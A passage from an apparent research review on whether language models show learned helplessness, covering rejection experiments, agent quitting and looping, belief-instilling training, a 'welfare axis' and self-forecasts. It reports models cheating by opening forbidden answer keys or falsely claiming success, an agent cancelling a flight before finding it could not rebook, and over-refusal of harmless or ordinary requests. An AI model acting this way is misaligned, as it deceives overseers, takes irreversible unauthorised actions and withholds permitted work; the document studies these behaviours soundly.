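| A distressed user in a crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Each conversation then ended with an unrelated question about a refrigerator, and frustration fell to nearly zero. The dogs, by contrast, still failed a day later in another apparatus. The rejections were all still in Gemma's context, so a record of failure was not enough to sustain the distress once the subject changed. However, the model's answers to a questionnaire about its mood were still more negative than in the control conversations.

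Jhaveri and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios to see how rejection affected behaviour. Gemma received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then could misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with something false, opening a forbidden answer key, or quitting. It misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections.

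Nearly all of the increase in misbehaviour came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one case, Gemma wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches and would now read the file. Quitting also counted as misbehaviour but contributed little to the increase. An agent that expected its actions to achieve nothing would have no reason to look for the answers. Gemma seems to have abandoned one method for another that was much more likely to work.

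The study's closest equivalent to the dogs' shuttle box is an error-correction test, in which Gemma had to fix a mistake in a worked arithmetic solution. Gemma was capable of the task, which was unrelated to the earlier rejections. Something like learned helplessness should have made Gemma do worse on the test after rejection, but it did not do worse.

The researchers also read the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise frustration and desperation. A reading one standard deviation higher on either probe was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehaviour, after adjusting for the number of rejections. For a model that misbehaves 49% of the time, that is a rise to about 56%. How frustrated the model sounded did not predict misbehaviour.

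That makes the probes more informative than the tone, but it doesn't show that desperation caused the cheating. When Jhaveri and colleagues added the desperation signal to the model's activity, a technique called steering, misbehaviour fell slightly, about as much as when they added a random signal of the same size. The added signals were small, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role.

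### Giving every model the same conversation

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make Gemma less reactive. The training that worked best combined 6,000 of its own correct arithmetic solutions, retold in a calm voice, with 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted mistake. This reduced the effect of rejection on frustration by 1.78 points. Calm solutions without the episodes reduced it by 1.18 points, and solutions in a neutral voice with the episodes reduced it by 1.20. Because the effect shrank even without the episodes, they are not a true parallel to the escape training that protected dogs from helplessness, despite the resemblance. The episodes kept the model good at correcting errors.

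A lower distress score after training is hard to interpret because each reply becomes part of the model's context. Gemma's own distressed replies make its later replies more distressed, and a model that has learned to write calmly has a calmer transcript to respond to. The score could therefore fall a lot even if the model responded to any given transcript almost as before.

The identical-history test removes this problem:

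1. The original Gemma goes through a conversation with seven rejections.
2. The researchers save the transcript, including all of Gemma's own replies.
3. Each retrained version receives exactly that transcript and writes the next reply.

Any consistent difference in that reply must come from the weights, since every version reads the same text. On these transcripts, all five retrained versions showed less frustration and misbehaved less than the original. The version trained on neutral solutions misbehaved 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the original.

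Most of that improvement had little to do with rejection, because the retrained versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations. Only two kinds of training clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused. Giving the model a joyful character reduced it by 12.5 points, and training on invented documents that described failed attempts as a normal part of any long effort reduced it by 18.7 points. Both also made the model worse at correcting errors. Training a model to react less negatively to failure may also make it less likely to detect failure, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

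### Are these measures arbitrary?

Jhaveri and colleagues measured what they call "functional welfare", meaning behaviour and internal activity that resemble signs of doing well or badly and that vary with the model's own estimate of how well it is meeting its goals. This definition does not require the model to feel anything. One of their measures is a "welfare axis", a direction in the model's internal activity that other researchers had linked to success and failure.

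Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that attempts to measure the welfare of AI systems fail for two reasons. The first is that developers shape the signs of welfare along with the rest of the model, so ordinary training decisions can create or erase the evidence. For example, training on 280 pairs of replies was enough to make Gemma's distress all but disappear. The second is that no independent test could expose a faulty welfare score, whereas if a test overrates a model's coding ability, the code will eventually fail.

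Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps explain behaviour. They argue that if training can remove one sign without changing anything else, there was no underlying state worth positing, but if all the signs change together, the training has changed the state itself. They propose checking whether different measures agree, whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a difference due to training survives the identical-history test.

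The researchers report that the first two checks succeeded only in part. Every measure shifted towards distress, but in different situations. The frustration probe did not change significantly on the impossible puzzles, although the judge rated the replies as highly frustrated. The desperation probe was highest when the user was in crisis, a situation that involved no rejection.

The reply works well for behaviour, because whether a model opened a forbidden file is a fact regardless of the concept used to explain it. It is less convincing as an argument that a single state underlies the behaviour, and Jhaveri and colleagues themselves suspect a family of related states. The sceptics' objection is weaker against learned helplessness than against welfare or an efficacy belief, because anyone can check whether a subject fails the test, while researchers have to infer an efficacy belief.

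### What models report about their own state

Asking a model how it feels is probably the weakest of these measures. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four leading models from late 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. It also had a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning the model to a neutral state, but the tool did nothing.

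After using the tool, the models rated their discomfort 1.17 points lower on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (rated 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (rated 3). Nothing had improved, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. The tool's description alone produced the whole effect, even when the tool returned a bland message. In two of the four models, instructions to ignore such language and report only on their progress did not suppress the effect.

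The models chose when to use the tool, so some of the fall may be ratings drifting back down from a high point. That can't explain all of it, because a second tool, which only checked the system's status, had less effect in every model and none in Claude Opus 4.5.

Szeider leaves open whether the ratings misreport the model's state or correctly report a state that a few soothing words can change. Either way, the ratings are poor evidence of how much control a model has or thinks it has. The result also resembles the earlier finding that students were helped by a button they never pressed. Szeider measured only ratings, so it is unclear whether false relief would also improve a model's performance.

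### Quitting too early and never stopping

The clearest examples of giving up come from tests by government AI institutes in several countries. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two unnamed models' attempts at hacking puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text. Model F declared that it was giving up, or stopped making progress, in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with less than 10% for Model E. After the system repeatedly rejected one of its answers, Model F wrote that the puzzle was probably "too difficult for me to solve with my current skills".

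Quitting may often have been reasonable, even though this sounds like a belief about the model's own ability. Model E kept going and used its entire text allowance in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder puzzles. Doubling the allowance barely improved its results. In about 40% of Model F's failed attempts, the record also contained signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file.

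There is more reason to think that Model F sometimes quit too soon on the easier puzzles. It solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not on others, so some of the attempts it abandoned might have succeeded if it had continued. Model E also solved more puzzles overall, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to Model E's persistence.

Even if Model F quit too soon, that would not be learned helplessness, because it gave up on the puzzle it was failing at. Nobody tested whether failing one puzzle made it try less at the next.

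Model E had the opposite problem and often repeated itself. In 28.9% of its runs, it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12.4% for Model F. In 55.3% of its runs, it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row, compared with 3.6% for Model F. In one run, the agent got stuck repeatedly announcing that it was giving up.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers an explanation for such loops, reporting that six small models became more likely to repeat a faulty command after seeing it fail. The study measured how likely each model, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, was to write the command before and after the transcript recorded its failure. Among four possible commands, the probability of choosing the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

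To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. This splits the change into two parts:

change in log-probability = effect of the command's text + effect of marking it as a failure

The first part accounted for 83% of the total. The models were mostly copying text from their context, and the error message did little to stop them. Telling them not to repeat the command didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong worked best, removing 76% of the effect.

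Copying weakens as models get larger, so these figures may not carry over to leading systems. But copying could help explain why Gemma became so much less distressed when it couldn't see its earlier replies. It also makes helplessness harder to identify from success rates, because an agent stuck in a loop and one that has stopped trying both fail. To distinguish them, experimenters need to count how often an agent acts and how many different things it tries.

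Agents also act when they ought to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was fine to carry out, while the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. An agent that always acted, or always refused, would get no pair right. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. A typical mistake was to act first and decline afterwards. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook might cancel it and only then find that it could not make the new booking. Training that simply discouraged giving up might well make this mistake more common.

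### Recovering from one error and then another

Success after a setback might teach an agent that its actions work, if failure can teach it the opposite. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some data that seem relevant. It reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help.

The researchers then picked out cases in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another in the same task. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of cases when it was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from an error helps agents deal with similar ones.

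Recovering from one error may make an agent more likely to recover from a later one, but these figures can't show it. Every pair begins with an error that the agent recovered from, so there is no comparison with later errors that followed a failed recovery. Some types of error are also easier to fix than others, and an error that an agent has just fixed is more likely to be one of the easier types.

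An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that half of all error types are easy and half are hard, that agents recover from easy errors 90% of the time and from hard ones 20% of the time, and that they never learn anything from recovering. Given that an agent has recovered from its first error, the chance that it was an easy one is:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

The agent will then recover from a second error of the same type 77% of the time (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2), and from an error of another type, picked at random from a large number of types, 55% of the time. This gap is close to the one Duan and colleagues found, even though the agent here does no learning.

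The recovery rate for different types of error is more relevant to an efficacy belief, because a general belief should help with new kinds of error. That rate is 47.5%, slightly below the 52% for all errors in the data, so there is no sign of a general boost. The comparison is rough, though, because tasks in which agents make several errors are probably harder than average. A better experiment would run two copies of an agent, let only one fix its first error, and then give both the same second error.

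### Rejection, punishment and playing a part

Rejection combines a lack of control with negative feedback on the model's last answer, which is a kind of punishment and also gives the model a good reason to change its approach. The comparison conversations in these studies replaced rejections with milder replies, so they resemble the unexposed group in a triadic design, not the group that could control its outcomes. None of the experiments yoked outcomes, so none can show how much of the effect came from lack of control.

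Language models may also be acting out human reactions that they have read about, as Schulz and Scheuber warned. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, had agents based on the model Llama 3 70B take the part of students in Hiroto's noise experiment. They compared plain agents with agents that had extra modules for simulating a human mind:

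| Subjects | Failures in the helpless group | Failures in the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 13% and 11% |
| Plain agents | 5% | 8% and 5% |
| With simulated emotions | 55% | 7% and 4% |
| With reflection on their own personality | 61% | 5% and 7% |
| With all modules | 53% | 11% and 7% |

The paper describes the helpless group as the one that could stop the noise, presumably by mistake. Whether the same language model showed helplessness depended on the software around it. Agents with the emotion module followed rules that made bad moods build up and fade slowly, so their discouragement isn't surprising. Their close match with people is evidence that they imitate people well or were well designed, rather than evidence of what losing control does to a language model.

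Schulz and Scheuber's comparison with a "told copy" is hard to apply here, because a model's experience of a conversation consists of reading it. Gemma became just as distressed when its history was pasted into one message as when the exchange happened turn by turn. In the identical-history test, the retrained versions responded to rejections that a different model had received. A model that is only playing a desperate character can also cause real effects, for example by opening a forbidden file because the character would.

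A yoked conversation would address several of these problems and be easy to run. One copy of a model would try to work out a hidden rule from honest feedback. A second copy would receive the same sequence of "right" and "wrong" as the first, whatever it guessed. The model would have to be unable to check the rule for itself, since in arithmetic the second copy could see that the feedback was false. Using two colours to stand for "right" and "wrong" would make the exchange less like a humiliation and give the model less of a role to act out. Both copies, along with a third that had received no feedback, would then move on to a different task that they could solve. The first two would have had the same number of failures, but only the first would have had any influence over when they stopped.

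## Whether language models hold a general belief about their own competence

A language model that quits or cheats after repeated rejection may be reacting only to the text in its context. To count as an efficacy belief, an internal state would have to affect the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks and rise or fall with the results of its actions. Researchers have found states that affect behaviour on unrelated tasks, but nobody has shown that uncontrollable outcomes change them.

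Most of this research concerns competence, which is not quite the same as control. The two are hard to tell apart within one task. If a lock is jammed, or if someone doesn't know how to pick it, trying opens the door no more often than not trying, so ΔP is zero in both cases. But someone who is bad at picking locks should expect to fail at the next door too, while a jammed lock is no reason to expect trouble there.

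### Training on the reactions of someone who feels incapable

According to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, a few core beliefs about oneself shape what a person thinks, notices and does. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this theory to predict how training would change a language model. They picked three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, they had a language model write short first-person reactions as someone holding each belief. The final set had about 343 reactions per belief, and at most 1.2% of them contained words naming the belief.

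The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time. They then gave each one a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis covered five kinds of response that the models had not been trained to give: general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what one notices or remembers, and explanations of events. Nine clinicians who had not seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

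In this test, Wu and colleagues counted the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. Before training, the average belief accounted for a sixth of the choices. Training on a belief raised its share by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Tone, wording and a single direction

Any training on chatty first-person text might have shifted the answers, so Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on neutral reactions to the same situations. In every comparison, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did.

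Shared wording explains only part of the effect. None of the questionnaire's replies appeared word for word in the training text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the one-third of items whose matching replies most resembled the training text, relative to the other replies, shifted by 39 points, while the one-third with the least resemblance shifted by 15.

Training might also have made the models gloomier or more cheerful in general. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose a reply with the trained tone, negative or positive, 76.9% of the time. If only tone mattered, each of the three beliefs with that tone would get a third of those choices, or 25.6% of the total, about 9 points more than before training. The trained belief gained 23.1 points, so tone accounts for roughly two fifths of the shift in this model. Training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable", and the clinicians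 often confused those two as well.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the belief in the models' internal activity. They measured how training had changed that activity on the 12 items asking for an immediate reaction, the kind of response the models had practised. They then added the average change to one layer of each untrained model. This shifted answers to the other kinds of question by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5 in Gemma-4-E4B and 5.8 in Qwen3-8B, which was 30 to 60% of the effect of training.

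This is fairly good evidence that one internal change can affect many kinds of answers. But the researchers scored the steered models on the questionnaire, not on their willingness to attempt a task, so the results meet only half of the test for an efficacy belief.

### Withholding answers the model could give

The behavioural tests covered five sets of trained models: three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each test, Wu and colleagues predicted in advance which pair of beliefs would differ most. Four of the measures bear on helplessness. The table gives the range across the five sets, with each figure showing the negative version minus the positive one:

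| Measure | Incapable minus capable | Worthless minus worthy | Unlovable minus lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" (points) | +6.8 to +15.8 | +0.8 to +7.4 | −0.6 to +6.2 |
| Stopping after being told an answer was wrong (points) | +9.2 to +13.9 | +1.9 to +12.5 | +0.1 to +9.8 |
| Giving up on hard problems (points) | +9.4 to +20.9 | +10.2 to +14.4 | −1.6 to +10.7 |
| Stated confidence (scale of 1 to 9) | −2.33 to −0.73 | −2.45 to −1.39 | −1.36 to −0.85 |

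The "I don't know" result best fits a belief about competence. Wu and colleagues added that option to 817 multiple-choice questions, many of which have popular wrong answers. Without the option, the incapable and capable versions answered about the same number correctly. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the incapable versions gave "I don't know" a probability of 9.8 to 20.3%, compared with 3.1 to 4.4% for the capable versions. The incapable versions' probability was 2.7 to 5.6 times as high, depending on the set.

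Copying is an unlikely explanation. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions written for "incapable", and in 5 of the reactions written for "worthless", which had a smaller effect on this test.

The behaviours most like helplessness are less specific to competence. In four of the five sets, training on "worthless" increased stopping after a rejection nearly as much as training on "incapable" did. It also had a larger effect than "incapable" on giving up on hard problems in four sets. Wu and colleagues attribute the giving up to negativity in general. This explanation is a little too simple, because training on "unlovable" hardly affected giving up in Llama-3.1-8B.

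Because all of these figures compare a negative version with a positive one, they can't show whether training made the incapable version too reluctant to answer or the capable version too ready to answer. The measures of behaviour also come from the probabilities of prepared replies, not from observing a model work on a problem and abandon it. A model counted as stopping if it gave a higher probability to a sentence that ended the attempt than to one that began a new attempt.

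### A belief or a role

A model can produce the same behaviour without the training. Wu and colleagues reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task by putting the belief in the prompt. One sentence in the prompt made four models give up on hard problems more often, by 21 to 34 points, a larger increase than training had produced in any of them.

This is close to the "told copy" that Schulz and Scheuber recommend as a check. Wu and colleagues conclude that the behaviour follows from the belief, however the model gets it. But the model could equally be playing an incapable character, which a prompt can request and training can make habitual. The effect on the questionnaire persisted when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, or when there was no such prompt, though it shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. If the model was playing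 a role, it therefore continued to do so after the prompt changed.

The belief was also probably not about the model itself. Wu and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam, who appeared in some of the training text, and Jordan, who never did. Judgements about the model, Sam and Jordan shifted by similar amounts, however the training text had been presented. This suggests a general expectation that everyone will fail rather than a belief about the model's own abilities, though such an expectation could still make the model stop trying.

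A further check weakens the case for a belief that responds to situations. Training can make some replies more likely whatever the question is, so the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the bare instruction "Say something". The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 23 points to 6.1, and what remained was no longer specific to the trained belief. A shift that appears whatever the question is could reflect either a deep conviction of incompetence or a verbal habit. The "I don't know" result is harder to explain as a verbal habit because it concerns short factual questions that look nothing like the training text.

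Contrary evidence would help to distinguish them. If an incapable model had a belief about its competence, solving ten problems in a row and receiving honest feedback each time should make it more willing to try an eleventh. Wu and colleagues did not test this prediction, nor did they test long conversations.

They also instilled the belief with text, rather than by having a model act and find that its actions made no difference. The experiment therefore shows what an expectation of incompetence could do once a model had it, but not whether losing control would produce one. One way to find out would be to give the "I don't know" test to the yoked copies that Schulz trained, along with their twins and the reference copies.

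### A direction for how well things are going

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started with rewards and punishments and avoided emotional text as far as they could. They trained several language models on a maze made of emoji with no obvious good or bad meaning, such as a ruler and a card index. At each step a model chose one of four directions. Landing on one symbol earned 20 points, landing on another lost 10, and an ordinary step lost 0.1.

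After training, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity for moves that led to the reward and subtracted the average for other moves. They did the same for moves that led to the punishment. The two resulting directions were nearly opposite, and together they form the welfare axis that Jhaveri and colleagues later used with Gemma. Han and colleagues interpret this axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

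The axis had effects far from the maze. Adding the punishment direction to a model's activity led it to:

- describe its own state more negatively and express less certainty
- refuse more requests, including harmless ones
- backtrack excessively while working through a problem

Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. Without steering, the models' activity also leaned towards the reward side when they answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence.

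Both directions worked in models that had never seen the maze, and the researchers found similar effects in models trained only to predict text. They conclude that the maze training used a representation the models already had. The effects persisted when the researchers swapped which emoji brought the reward, and when they changed the model's size, its family or the training algorithm. The effects also largely survived when examples of good moves to imitate replaced the rewards, so reward is not essential. The axis might simply represent the difference between a right move and a wrong one.

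### How opposite the directions are

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exact opposites. Some of the opposition between the reward and punishment directions comes from how they are calculated. Each is the average activity for rewarded or punished moves, minus the mean of the averages for the other two kinds of move, one of which is neutral. If the three averages are equally far apart, the two directions are 120 degrees apart and their cosine is −0.5, even though the average for reward is no further from punishment than from neutral. If the neutral average lies exactly halfway between the other two, the cosine is −1.

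The original paper's figure was about −0.85, according to davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, a replication shared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It reports these results:

| Model | Cosine in later layers | Learned the maze? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 | Not yet |
| Qwen3-14B, later in training | −0.86 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | No |

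The larger Qwen model closely matches the original result. The smaller model's cosine is close to what three equally distant points would give, so it is weak evidence on its own of a scale running from bad to good. Han and colleagues checked for this problem in their own models by subtracting only the neutral average, which would give equally distant points a cosine of +0.5, and the directions still opposed each other. In the replication, the opposition appeared only once a model had learned the maze, though one failed run is limited evidence.

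### Success or control

The maze can't show whether the axis tracks control, because every model had full control over its outcomes. Moving towards the right symbol brought the reward, and moving towards the wrong one brought the punishment. The axis separates good results from bad ones, and rewards given regardless of what the model did might register on it exactly as earned ones do.

*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a similar direction in Qwen3-8B. In tests on 455 problems from a mathematics competition, activity along this direction was higher on those where the model tended to call its answer correct, and the difference was present before the model gave that verdict. Activity dropped when the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

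Han and colleagues found that the punishment direction makes words for impossibility more likely, as well as words for failure. Impossibility is closer than failure to a lack of control, since it means no action will help. However, the helpless dogs sat still, while a model that backtracks excessively is still searching, so its behavior doesn't look much like passivity.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises another difficulty, which is that the axis combines a record of whether the model is succeeding with its reactions to failure, some of which go further than the failure warrants. Steering towards punishment may therefore have the same effect as falsely telling the model that the task is going badly. Doubting an answer and starting again are sensible responses to being told this, so they need not indicate a general belief that trying is pointless. Refusing a harmless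 request is harder to justify as a response.

Paired predictions, as in the studies of human control, could separate pessimism about success from pessimism about control. An experimenter would steer a model and ask for the chance of success after each of two actions. Invented numbers show the patterns to look for:

| Model's state | Forecast for action A | Forecast for action B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
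| Before steering | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expects less success | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expects less control | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the model expects worse results but still expects its choice to affect them. In the third, it expects the same results on average but does not expect either action to work better than the other. Researchers could also use a yoked maze to test this without steering, by comparing activity along the axis in a copy that has control and in its yoked copy.

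### Forecasts before and after failure

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed is a more direct way to measure a belief about competence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began by asking models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

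Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one Python task. The model gained a dollar if it accepted and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. If the model succeeds with probability p, accepting earns it 2p − 1 dollars on average, which is positive when p is above one half. They chose the contracts so that there was an even chance that the model could complete each one, and ran 512 such sequences.

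Only some models learned caution from their results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had lowered its acceptance rate to about half, which is ideal, while GPT-4.1's rate had barely changed. All of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, kept forecasting success more than half the time, even though they could complete only half of the contracts.

The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they hardly improved at picking out the ones they could complete. A general belief about competence would have roughly this effect, since failures would make a model warier of all problems and not just one type. But acceptances fell much further than the models' forecasts of success, a difference Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Judging a model's belief in its competence only by how often it accepts contracts would therefore exaggerate how far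 that belief had fallen.

Declining contracts could also lead to the trap from the Bayesian example, because a model never found out whether it could have completed a contract it declined. Nine contracts are too few to show whether any model would get stuck.

Experience within a single task doesn't reliably lower models' forecasts of success. On 499 longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every action, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents' estimates were less accurate after they had seen a proposed solution than before they started. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), by contrast, eight models acting in physical or simulated surroundings first expected almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result, though they still tended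 to be overconfident at the end.

Explicit correction has a clearer effect, though a small one. In a memory test from *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), feedback on mistakes lowered the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 14%. The reduction was greater when the models had more items to remember. The test measured the models' confidence in the same task they received feedback on.

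### What self-ratings measure

An agent that gives the same forecast on every task may hold a general belief about its competence, or it may just be giving a stock answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent that did simulated household tasks. Before any training in forecasting, and when set to always choose its most probable output, the agent gave its chance of success as exactly 0.50 at the start of all 64 tasks in one test. Its actual success rate in the main experiment was about 20%. An experimenter might take the repeated 0.50 as a stable view of the agent's abilities, when it may only have been a stock answer.

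Models assess their own answers more informatively when asked more specific questions. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 for confidence and six other qualities. Ratings of ability and of the effort required usually predicted mistakes at least as well as confidence did. Replacing confidence with the best rating improved the separation of right from wrong answers by about 7 to 10 points on average, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem were much less useful.

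So these models' competence ratings carry information that their mood ratings mostly lack. In the training experiment, by contrast, "worthless" and "incapable" had similar effects on giving up. A model may be able to rate its competence separately from its mood even though both influence whether it tries. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected a rating for each answer, with no history of success or failure, and do not claim that the ratings come from genuine introspection.

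### Whether failure spreads to other tasks

None of these experiments tests whether failing at one kind of task lowers a model's forecasts for another. The contracts come closest, but all were for Python programming. Granwald and colleagues did show that people's expectations in two different games are correlated. An equivalent experiment on models could first give them programming contracts and then ask them to forecast their performance in translation or geography.

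Some spread across subjects would be reasonable, because a model that is weak in one subject is often weak in others. *LADDER* (2026) used models' results on four questions in each subject to predict their results on the next four. Separate estimates for each subject predicted better than a single overall success rate in only two of six setups. Estimates based on four questions were bound to be noisy, but an agent that has tried something only a few times has the same problem.

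A simple calculation gives a standard for how far a forecast should fall. Suppose a model expects to succeed on 70% of tasks in both programming and translation. Across comparable models, success rates in the two subjects vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r. If failures lower the programming forecast by 20 points, the translation forecast should fall by about 20r points:

| Correlation between subjects | Programming forecast | Reasonable translation forecast |
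|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If the correlation were 0.5, a translation forecast of 60% would be a sound inference, but a forecast of 45% would be an overreaction. To study helplessness, an experimenter would also need a yoked copy and would have to check whether that copy later attempted fewer translations that it could complete.

### Refusals as "learned incapacity"

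*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* also concerns models that withhold abilities they have, but it has much less evidence, since it analyses only one conversation of 86 turns. The model readily assessed outside companies and even fictional organisations, but when the user asked about its own provider or internal policies, it said that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. The paper sorts the replies into normal performance, refusals and remarks about the model's own role, and finds that these remarks tended to accompany refusals.

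The comparison between topics suggests that the model could assess organisations in general, but it may have lacked the information to assess this one, so some of the refusals may have been accurate. Wu and colleagues addressed this problem by testing whether each version could answer a question when "I don't know" wasn't an option.

The paper also offers a formula. It defines a gap, G = A − C, where A is the pressure to comply with policy and C is the model's competence, and makes the tendency to refuse depend on that gap:

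tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + exp(−βG))

Here β sets how sharply refusals respond to the gap. The paper infers both A and C from the conversation instead of measuring them separately, so the formula can describe any pattern of refusals after the fact but can't predict one. The paper also treats the absolute size of the gap as the severity of learned incapacity. With β = 1, a model with A = 5 and C = 1 has a refusal tendency of 98%, and one with A = 1 and C = 5 has a tendency of 2%. Both gaps have a size of 4, so the two models count as equally incapacitated, even though one nearly always refuses and the other almost never does.

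The model refused on a narrow set of topics and performed normally everywhere else. Even taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect from a general belief about its own competence. The paper makes no claim about what caused the refusals.

A yoked experiment could test the idea properly. One copy of a model would earn rewards for declining questions about a certain company. A second copy would answer the same questions and receive the same rewards as the first, regardless of its own responses. A third would answer them without rewards. Ordinary reward learning predicts that only the first copy will refuse more often afterwards. Learned helplessness predicts that the second copy will attempt fewer questions than the third, even on topics unrelated to the company.
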